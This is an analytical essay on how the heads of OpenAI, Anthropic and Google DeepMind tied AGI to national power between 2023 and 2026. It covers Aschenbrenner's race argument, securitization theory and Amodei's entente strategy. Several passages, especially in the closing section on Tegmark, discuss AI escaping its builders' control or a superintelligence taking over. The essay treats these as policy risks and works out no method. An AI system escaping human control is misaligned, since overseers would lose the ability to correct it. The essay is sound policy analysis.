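# How the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tied AGI to national power, 2024–2025

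## The companies, the terms and the change of tone in 2024

In 2024 and 2025 the heads of three companies that build advanced artificial intelligence argued in public about how it would change the balance of power between states. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and which released ChatGPT in 2022. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and other former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind in London. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures. All three expected AI to match humans at most mental work, possibly within a few years, but they wanted different things from governments. Altman called for a US-led coalition to build AI according to democratic principles, Amodei for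 a coalition of democracies that would keep its lead by denying China chips, and Hassabis for international scientific cooperation.

Their essays, op-eds and testimony show what each man was willing to argue in front of officials, customers and investors, but are poor evidence of his motives. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, Altman's July 2024 op-ed urged Washington to work with companies on data centers and power plants. OpenAI needed both. The limits on chip sales that Anthropic supported would also hold back its Chinese competitors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that talk of an AGI race casts the developers as strategic assets and helps them shape the rules that bind them. That may well be right, but self-interest explains almost anything a chief executive asks for. It cannot explain why Altman moved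 from proposing licences in 2023 to wanting lighter rules in 2025, because either would have suited a company that could afford to comply with licensing.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, but the three men set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hassabis sets a stricter standard that requires all human cognitive abilities, including scientific invention. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and runs in millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Comparing AI to a country already leans towards geopolitics, since countries have to take account of one another.

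Superintelligence, the stage after AGI, means AI far more capable than any human expert. Most of the claims about military dominance are about superintelligence. They apply to AGI only if AGI could soon take over AI research and build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Training needs compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply, and produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A government that wants to control AI can therefore restrict access to chips before training or guard the weights afterwards.

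Export controls are US rules that restrict sales abroad of advanced chips, chip-making tools and, in some cases, AI models. They apply mainly to chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, under rules that also applied to foreign firms. In October 2023 it added more technologies to the controls and changed the performance thresholds above which a chip is restricted.

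Washington and the AI field probably influenced each other. Washington was treating compute as a matter of national security almost two years before Altman's op-ed. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the controls, traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint partly to AI safety researchers, including Jack Clark, who co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and later co-founded Anthropic.

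### The vocabulary of 2023

In May 2023 the leading labs talked about AI mainly as a hazard. On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

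When Durbin asked how any American agency could deal with AI built elsewhere, Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He granted that the idea sounded naive but thought it workable because few companies made the necessary chips and the United States had power over those companies.

Six days later Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave details of the proposal. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA" with authority over any project above a set level of capability or compute. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The three men thought that tracking compute and energy use might make such an agency workable. To coordinate the leading projects, they suggested that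 governments could merge them into a joint one, or that developers could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grew each year. Models below the threshold would be exempt from all of these measures, including licences and audits. The proposal mentions no rival state. It treats the technology itself as the danger, and its rules would apply to every developer near the frontier, including OpenAI.

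On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk, along with AI professors from Chinese universities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short and named no policy, so it committed its signatories to very little. It is still a useful baseline, because it shows that the three men could sign the same description of the problem a year before the arguments about national power.

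Altman had already raised the national theme in 2023, when he told the same Senate hearing that developing AI with democratic values meant that "US leadership is critical". But he mentioned it near the end of a statement about safety and benefits, and the leadership he had in mind included setting standards that other countries would join.

### "Situational Awareness"

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner released a 165-page series of essays that made a much more hardline version of the national argument. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes, so he too had a stake in being believed.

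In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that the compute used to train leading models was roughly tripling each year and that the efficiency of the algorithms was growing at about the same rate. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could then automate AI research, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and produce superintelligence.

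In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he then compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead and tens of thousands of Iraqi dead. He thought superintelligence might even let its owner disable a rival's nuclear forces. The hardest step in the argument is unproved, however. The Gulf War shows what a lead of a few decades in deployed weapons can do, but not that a year's lead in software would produce a military lead of that size.

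Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead to China. China could already make usable chips, he wrote, could build power stations faster, and could steal the algorithms or weights from labs with weak security. He dismissed an international safety treaty as "fanciful", at least for the early phase around superintelligence, because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign would also see what it could gain by breaking the treaty. He argued that safety itself required a lead, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could pause for six months without falling behind.

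He concluded that the US government would take charge. *The Project*, a later chapter, predicts some form of government AGI program by 2027 or 2028. He thought outright nationalization was possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily" and Congress paying for chips and power. He considered licensing and safety standards, the remedies proposed the year before, a "category error". He insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but in the same chapter he also recommended the government project, calling it the only sane option and urging an early start.

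OpenAI used the nuclear analogy before the change in tone, and Aschenbrenner used it after. OpenAI had borrowed the idea of inspectors, while Aschenbrenner's models were the Manhattan Project and the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. In his plan, the winning coalition would later offer inspectors and shared benefits to countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects.

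Many people rejected all or part of this. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, objected that the claims about AGI's imminence rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, though they accept that the competition could include a military arms race. Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, described a paper in which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued against any such government project. Hendrycks directed the center that had organized the extinction statement.

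Altman's op-ed appeared seven weeks after Aschenbrenner's essays. It is not known whether he had them in mind, but his version of the argument was milder. He still wanted an international body modeled on the IAEA or ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses. But this was now the last of four requests, after security against theft, infrastructure, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. All four were meant to help the democratic world win a contest that he believed it had to win. By May 2025 he was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his testimony two years earlier.

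Amodei's tone changed more. In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, he warned that a US-Chinese race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In October 2024 he set out his "entente strategy", a plan for democracies to gain military superiority through AI and share the benefits with states that joined them. Of the three, Hassabis changed his language the least from 2023.

### How a technology becomes a security question

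Framing is the choice of what a problem is about, and it makes some remedies look natural and others out of place. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If the model is described as a product, the natural remedies are consumer protection, liability law and perhaps antitrust. If it is described as a hazard, officials will want tests before release and a licence, because criminals could use it. If the same model is described as a strategic asset, the natural response is to guard its weights, keep chips from rivals and hurry the next model along.

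Securitization is the strongest kind of framing. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes. Someone with authority declares that a thing with a claim to survive (the "referent object", often the state) faces an existential threat, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. The declaration alone is only a "securitizing move", which succeeds when the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. For example, governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights after September 2001, although traffic accidents kill far more people each year.

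By this definition the extinction statement of 2023 was already close to a securitizing move, since it named a threat to survival, though it asked for no particular measure. In 2024 the referent object, the thing said to be in danger, changed from humanity to "the free world," whose "very survival" was at stake in Aschenbrenner's essays. Much of the danger he described came from AI in Chinese hands. Washington and Beijing have a reason to cooperate against a threat to all of humanity, but a threat from a rival gives each a reason to hurry. It also introduces the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind.

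A chief executive can present AGI as a security threat but cannot securitize it alone. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to AGI, stresses that legislatures and the public must accept the threat and tolerate the extraordinary response, and that they will do so more readily if the technology visibly approaches decisive military uses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that the companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security by early 2025, when they advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. It warns that this language reduces policy choices with several reasonable answers to yes-or-no questions of national survival. Some critics of securitization theory think climate change deserves to be securitized, and someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could say the same of AI. The theory does not establish whether a given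 threat is real, so evidence is needed to judge whether Amodei and Altman were right about China and the value of a lead.

### The main texts, July 2024 to December 2025

- **25 July 2024:** Altman, "Who will control the future of AI?", op-ed in The Washington Post.
- **October 2024:** Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace", the essay that contains the entente strategy.
- **January 2025:** Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, op-ed in The Wall Street Journal on keeping America's AI advantage.
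- **January 2025:** OpenAI, "Economic Blueprint", its policy proposals for the incoming administration.
- **January 2025:** Amodei, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", his reply to the success of a Chinese lab.
- **February 2025:** Amodei, statement on the Paris AI Action Summit.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic and OpenAI, separate submissions to the White House on the AI Action Plan.
- **April 2025:** Hassabis, interview with TIME on AGI and international cooperation.
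- **8 May 2025:** Altman, testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.
- **June 2025:** Hassabis, interview with Steven Levy in WIRED.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI, "AI progress and recommendations", on shared safety standards and work with governments on superintelligence.

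## Sam Altman's case for democratic AI built in the United States

In his Washington Post op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", Altman presents a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and open up access to it. In the other, governments or movements that do not share their values use it to tighten and extend their power. Altman writes, "There is no third option", in a passage that Ma (2024) quotes at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*.

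Altman argued that the United States was ahead but could not count on keeping its lead, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake it. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world" and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. The remark and the plan show ambition but not how close Russia or China had come to matching the United States.

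Altman credited the American lead in AI to a political system that had let companies, entrepreneurs and academics research and build. That explanation matters for his later arguments because, if freedom produced the lead, regulation endangers it. But capital and access to the best chips probably also mattered, and neither depends much on light regulation.

According to Axios, Altman expected authoritarian governments that led in AI to keep its scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves, force American and other companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons. These claims are much more modest than Aschenbrenner's about disabling nuclear forces, and easier to believe, since governments already do most of these things without AGI. For the same reason, they are weak evidence that everything depends on who is ahead, though Altman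 made a fair case that authoritarian AI would be bad. A government can demand user data from any company that operates on its territory, whether or not the country leads in AI, and a country in second place can still spy on its citizens.

### The four measures

Altman first called for better security. He wanted American companies, with the government's help, to develop better defenses for their data centers so that hackers could not steal model weights or training data. He then called for government and industry to build data centers and power plants together. He argued that early investment in fiber-optic and coaxial cable had kept the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades, and that AI needed similar investment.

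Altman used "commercial diplomacy" to mean clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips, training data and code could sit in the data centers that other countries were building. He also proposed giving foreign developers open-source models. According to Lockwood's reading notes, which quote the op-ed, he thought this would strengthen the American position because the contest was also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds".

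The last measure Altman proposed was to create new institutions that would set norms for AI, emphasize safety and include the Global South, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*. He offered the IAEA and ICANN as models. He also suggested a fund that countries could use to expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". He wrote that setting global norms would require the United States to maintain a dialogue with China.

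The dialogue does not obviously fit with the claim that there is no third option. The two may be compatible if the slogan is about who leads, and the dialogue is a way to settle what rules both the leader and its rival keep. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades and still signed arms control treaties. On this reading, Altman wanted the United States to win the race and to negotiate while it was ahead.

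ICANN fits this plan better than the IAEA, Altman's other model. Countries accept ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998, largely because they want to be on the same network, and it has no power over what anyone builds. An ICANN for AI could grow out of American standards that other countries found convenient to adopt. An IAEA for AI would need to send inspectors into the most advanced labs, including Chinese ones, so its membership could not be limited to democracies. If China and the United States both accepted inspection, the result would look a lot like a third option, besides AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian states.

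The slogan also leaves out dangers that Altman had worried about. A democratic government could use AI to entrench itself. An AI system could also escape its builder's control. OpenAI's 2023 proposals focused on that danger, and the builder's nationality would do little to reduce it.

### The missing safety rules

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, responded the day the op-ed appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), he agreed that the United States needed better cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part of Altman's agenda "vaporware". He objected that Altman was asking for no immediate regulation, only for investments that would help his own business and an international organization that might exist one day. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott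 Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said Altman was following a familiar strategy of trying to make the AI sector a "national champion", an industry that presents itself as essential to American power and therefore deserving of subsidy.

Altman has a reasonable answer to part of this. Guarding model weights is a safety measure, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Binding rules in the United States would not apply to a lab in China, but a country with the best systems would have more say over international rules. A year earlier, Altman had also asked Congress to create a licensing system, but it had not done so.

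But none of this explains why he did not ask again. Congress could fund power plants and require safety tests in the same year, and a federal testing agency would have given American negotiators something to offer other countries. Green-Lowe's criticism holds for Altman's published text. Three of its measures could begin at once and would help OpenAI, while the one that might constrain the company had no date or settled form.

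### What "democratic" describes

OpenAI defined "democratic AI" in *AI in America*, the economic blueprint it published in January 2025. The definition included a free market with fair competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit as long as they follow common-sense standards, and a ban on governments using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

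These principles are good but more liberal than democratic. They protect people from the state and leave them free to choose products, but do not give voters a say in what AI companies build or when they release it. An unelected government could satisfy all of them by keeping its markets open and restraining its police.

OpenAI's case is stronger on access. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the company offered a free version. Wide access spreads some of the benefits that he expected autocrats to keep. But users of the free version do not set its rules, and OpenAI can change or withdraw it.

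In practice, OpenAI's use of "democratic" depended mostly on nationality and alliance. In the company's March submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, proposed sorting countries into three tiers. Countries could reach the top tier by committing to use AI in ways that promoted their citizens' freedoms, provided they posed little risk of passing American chips to China. China and a few aligned countries would make up the bottom tier and have no access to "democratic AI systems," which would exclude Chinese dissidents as well as the Chinese government. OpenAI was more flexible with the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, which became the first member of a partnership program that *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as "rooted in democratic values."

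Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the most hostile version of the self-government objection. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems without asking the public, while predicting that AI would take people's jobs and might kill everyone. Truthdig recalls that in 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, which OpenAI never created. He said that if he were not involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

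The polls Truthdig cites do not show that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise, as it claims. In one of them, a 2026 Pew poll, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. People can worry about a technology and want rules for it without wanting to ban it, and many of those who worry about AI presumably use it.

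Altman's best reply is that democracies rarely vote on a technology before it arrives. They govern cars, drugs and social media through legislatures and courts, often late and badly, but voters can replace their legislators, which Chinese citizens cannot do. So he only needs to show that OpenAI answers to a democratic government, even if the company itself isn't democratic. This defense seems right to me, but it depends on the public's ability to impose rules on OpenAI, and in 2025 the company asked Washington to limit the rules that states could impose.

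### The 2025 papers

OpenAI opened its January blueprint with the history of the car. Britain had some of the first cars, but the Red Flag Act of 1865 limited them to four miles per hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a flag. American officials built roads instead, and the United States came to dominate the industry. OpenAI wanted Washington to support AI as it had supported cars. The comparison leaves out that American governments later required driving licences and safety standards, and that the country still kept its car industry.

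OpenAI proposed that AI developers could volunteer to work with federal agencies on testing their models for national security risks, and in return Congress would shield them from state regulation of the same risks. *Star-Spangled AI*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called OpenAI's blueprint a pivot away from government oversight in the language of the right. That is a little too strong, because OpenAI still wanted federal evaluations, shared safety standards among allies and consequences for companies that broke the rules. But developers would choose whether to take part in the testing, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted a regulator that could refuse them a licence.

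The blueprint also extended the op-ed's contrast between two futures to investment. OpenAI estimated that global funds held $175 billion for AI projects and warned that any of it the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. Some of it might, but investors could also put the money into Europe, Japan or the Gulf, or not invest in AI at all.

Later in January, Altman stood with President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. The plan made the op-ed's second measure concrete, with a building site in Abilene, Texas. Altman could now use his argument to tell officials that private investors were ready and that quick permits and enough electricity were in the national interest. In May, Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* reported that the first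 data center in Abilene was still unfinished.

By March OpenAI had new evidence, the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lehane judged it at best equal to several American models but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He described DeepSeek as state-subsidized and state-controlled, and warned against using its models in critical infrastructure because the Chinese Communist Party could force the company to manipulate them. He added that Chinese law could make DeepSeek hand over user data. Those are real reasons for caution, but the government's power to make such demands does not necessarily mean that it runs the company.

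Lehane then used the narrowing lead to argue against two kinds of domestic rule. American state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March, and he wrote that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, giving China an advantage. He wanted Congress to override state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example. The complaint has some merit, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and a national legislature is a sensible place to settle a national question. But those bills were also what democratic control of AI looked like at the time, and OpenAI wanted to replace them with a federal program it described as "purely voluntary".

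Altman reasoned about copyright in much the same way. He argued that Chinese developers probably had access to the same books and articles and were unlikely to respect foreign copyright, so limits on American training data would weaken American labs and do little for authors. The same reasoning would apply to privacy and labor law, since a Chinese company that ignored those would gain an advantage too, but few people would drop those laws to match it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had already noticed when the op-ed appeared that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it.

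### Licensing in 2023 and 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called for an American-led AI "built on democratic values like freedom and transparency" to prevail over an authoritarian one. He also wrote that OpenAI was now confident it would reach AGI while Trump was in office, though he conceded that AGI was a "weakly defined term".

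In 2023, Altman told senators that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023). Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union in adopting a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Tech Brew (2025) contrasted this answer with his earlier support for licensing and noted that a different party now held power.

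Cruz had asked a leading question, and Altman was more moderate in answering other senators. According to the transcript that Lima-Strong (2025) published in Tech Policy Press, he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good" but that it could easily go too far, and that he had grown more afraid of this as he "learned more about how the world works". He supported outside testing of OpenAI's models. He didn't think the government's standards institute, NIST, needed to set AI standards, though he allowed that it could help. The other three witnesses all said that it was needed.

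Even so, the two positions conflict, because a licence is a form of prior approval. Altman could have told Cruz that a European process for ordinary products would be a mistake but that a licence for the few most dangerous systems would not. That answer would have preserved the 2023 proposal, which covered only models above a threshold.

His own forecast makes the change harder to explain. If AGI was less than four years away, the systems he had wanted to license in 2023 were much closer. He could reply that China was closer as well, and when Cruz asked about the American lead, he put it at "not a huge amount of time". A short lead is a reason to avoid slow rules, but it does not show that a test before release would take long enough to lose the lead, and Altman gave the senators no estimate. The closest he came was saying that OpenAI's products reached Europe some months late because of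 approval processes there. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford asking what had changed between the two hearings. The guess that follows in the post is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, and it is hard to find a better explanation in the testimony.

### Power through customers

In May 2025, Altman gave senators a fuller account of American power than he had in the op-ed, and he based it on market share. He said that the United States gains influence when people abroad choose iPhones and Google, and that he wanted "the whole world on the US stack", from chips to services like ChatGPT. He argued that customers would go elsewhere if rules kept American companies from getting data or infrastructure, or from offering good products. He admitted to "talking my book a little bit", meaning that the argument suited his company.

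The day before the hearing, OpenAI (2025) had launched OpenAI for Countries, an offer to other governments based on this view. OpenAI would help them build data centers on their own soil, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and raise funds for local start-ups. In exchange, partner countries would invest in Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects at first and promised to coordinate with the US government, later adding that this included the officials in charge of export controls. In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) presented a version of the offer to Europe and compared the task to how the United States and Europe had together built the world's financial system.

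The program resembles the fund Altman suggested in his 2024 op-ed, which countries committed to democratic protocols could draw on to expand their computing capacity. Under the 2025 program, countries would get help with data centers at home but would also invest some of their own money in Stargate. OpenAI mentioned "future directions for global democratic input to shape AI", which echoes the governance board of 2016, but gave no details.

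If American power comes from customers, export controls look less attractive, because a country that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. Lehane had sought a compromise in March. He wanted to keep the three tiers of the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which limited chip exports by country, but move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power they could buy. China would still be denied American chips. In August 2025 Altman went further and told reporters that he doubted chip controls on China would work, though he had included export rules among his four measures a year earlier. He had asked then for clarity about the controls and had not made them the center of his plan.

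### The brake in 2026

By late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, had matched frontier models. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a petition asking the U.S. government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control.

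Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. Axios also reported, without naming its source, that he had talked with the White House about building such tools, and that he wanted the government to hold them and decide through democratic processes when to use them, rather than leave that to any one company. Here "democratic" describes who governs AI, a meaning that OpenAI's 2025 policy papers had mostly left out.

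Altman wanted the ability to slow down but had not called for a slowdown. His main topic at the White House was the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's next, unreleased family of models. If the United States alone used an emergency brake, its lead would shrink, and by his reasoning in the 2024 op-ed, that would bring the authoritarian future closer. The brake would have to bind Chinese labs too, so it would depend on the dialogue with China that he had left to the last of the op-ed's four measures.

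## Dario Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies

In October 2024, less than three months after Altman's op-ed, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what the world might look like with powerful AI if "everything goes right". He thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and he was fairly optimistic about reducing poverty. He was much less sure about peace and governance, because he saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favors democracy. Unlike a disease, an autocrat can use AI too, and AI is likely to be good at surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats depend on. He concluded that democracies would have to secure a good outcome themselves.

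This starting point is bleaker than that of Altman, who credited the American lead to a free political system, as if freedom and technical progress tended to go together. Amodei wanted democracies to have "the upper hand" by the time powerful AI arrived, as he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"* (North, 2025). His reasons were that authoritarian states might otherwise overpower the democracies, and that democracies should be able to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second reason goes well beyond self-defense and makes it harder to persuade the governments his plan is aimed at.

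### The entente strategy

Amodei called his plan the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would first seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its AI supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the lead to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, the holdouts would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same terms and giving up the competition, so that they could share the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

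The lead does not have to be permanent, but it has to last long enough for the coalition to use it to build weapons and win over most of the world, both of which usually take years.

The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that has long advised the military, also used the name "entente", while others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". The word recalls the understanding between Britain, France and Russia before the First World War, a poor precedent for a plan meant to avoid a war.

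Amodei did not list the coalition's members, but the United States could not easily do without partners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions to govern AI, one of them a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands and East Asia, and that Britain and Canada have much of the talent. Those countries would have some leverage over Washington, but it is less clear that they would have a say in how an American company's model was used, including by the US military.

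Amodei compared the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", the program that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully, and the IAEA, one of Altman's models, grew out of the program. North calls the program a "damp squib" because the nuclear standoff continued, but that is too harsh, since it helped to produce a system of inspections. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

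AI would in one way be easier to share safely than a reactor, because the coalition could run the models in its own data centers and cut off any country that broke the terms. But recipients would depend on the coalition's goodwill for their medicine and much of their economy, and some governments would give up a lot to avoid that.

Amodei also wrote that if the plan worked, democracies might turn their superiority into a durable advantage, which could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991", in which Francis Fukuyama's hopes for liberal democracy came true. He meant the year the Soviet Union dissolved and the West's main rival gave up without a fight, whereas Aschenbrenner used 1991 to refer to the Gulf War. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's passage as an example of plans in which a democratic coalition wins first and then presses others to stop competing.

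The Soviet Union, however, collapsed as its economy failed and its republics left. It did not accept a bargain from a stronger coalition. The West's advantage also did not last, but Amodei thinks one might this time because AI could keep renewing it.

It is hard to see why autocrats would regard Amodei's bargain as an incentive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one version in which the coalition promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs if they accept limits on superintelligence. Amodei offered autocrats less. He wanted democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block, and thought there was a good chance that free information undermines authoritarian rule. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he added that democracies should empower their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies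 from the inside". Someone may reasonably want such governments to fall, but a ruler who accepted Amodei's terms would be giving up the best means of resisting these efforts.

### What the plan assumes

The strategy works only if the coalition's lead in AI is large enough to turn into military superiority and the AI obeys its owners. The coalition also has to stay democratic once it has this power, and its rivals must not attack while they still can.

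Amodei seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about the size of the lead. He wrote in a footnote to the 2024 essay that powerful AI would probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence would set the limits. He was writing about scientific progress outside AI, but the same limits should apply to a military lead, since weapons also need factories, tests and trained crews. By 2026 he was worried that recursive self-improvement could give the leader a "runaway advantage" and make it very hard to catch. If this later view is right, a small lead is much more valuable.

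Amodei mostly set aside the question of whether the AI would obey. In the 2024 essay he assumed an aligned AI, one that does not want to break laws or harm people, and wrote that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". That assumption is reasonable in an essay about benefits, but the entente strategy advises governments on what to do now, before anyone knows whether the assumption will hold.

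Rivals might also strike first. Amodei's plan gives China good reason to expect to be weaker later, which is what leads a state to start a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a serious danger. It proposes that the United States, in its own interest, limit its ability to "trample" its adversaries with powerful AI, because that ability is not worth the risk of war. This would weaken the military advantage that Amodei wants to use as leverage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which cites both Amodei and Altman when describing the view that democracies should build superintelligence first, calls such a race self-defeating. It has a point at least about the danger of war, since a more decisive advantage gives the other side more reason to prevent it, by sabotage if not by war.

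In 2024, Amodei wrote more about how AI could improve democracies than about whether the coalition would stay democratic. He suggested that AI might work alongside judges to make the law more impartial, help citizens find common ground, and ensure people received the public services they were entitled to. In 2026, he wrote much more about the danger that the coalition would not stay democratic.

### A race that nobody wins

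Tegmark teaches at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. He published his reply, also known as "The Hopium Wars", in the same month as Amodei's essay. He claimed that the entente strategy was against US national security interests, regardless of one's views on its ethics or on China.

He thinks that companies will probably build AI much more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. The country that finished first would then lose power to its own machines. The United States and China would both lose, whichever was ahead, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

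So each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AI that they cannot control. Tegmark's alternative is for each side to restrict such systems at home and build only controllable tools. Washington would not have to trust Beijing to do this, just as it can ban an unsafe drug without a treaty. It could also keep most of what people want from AI. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, has no means of taking control. The two countries could still compete to build tools like this, and both would want to keep other countries from building uncontrollable AI.

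Whether self-interest would stop a country from building superintelligence depends on p, the chance that the builders keep control of it. Suppose that controlling the first superintelligence is worth V to the country that builds it, and that losing control costs every country L. If China holds back, the United States gains by building superintelligence only if pV > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(V + L). If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, p has to be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. That is a lot of confidence to have when control is still an unsolved problem, and to that extent Tegmark is right.

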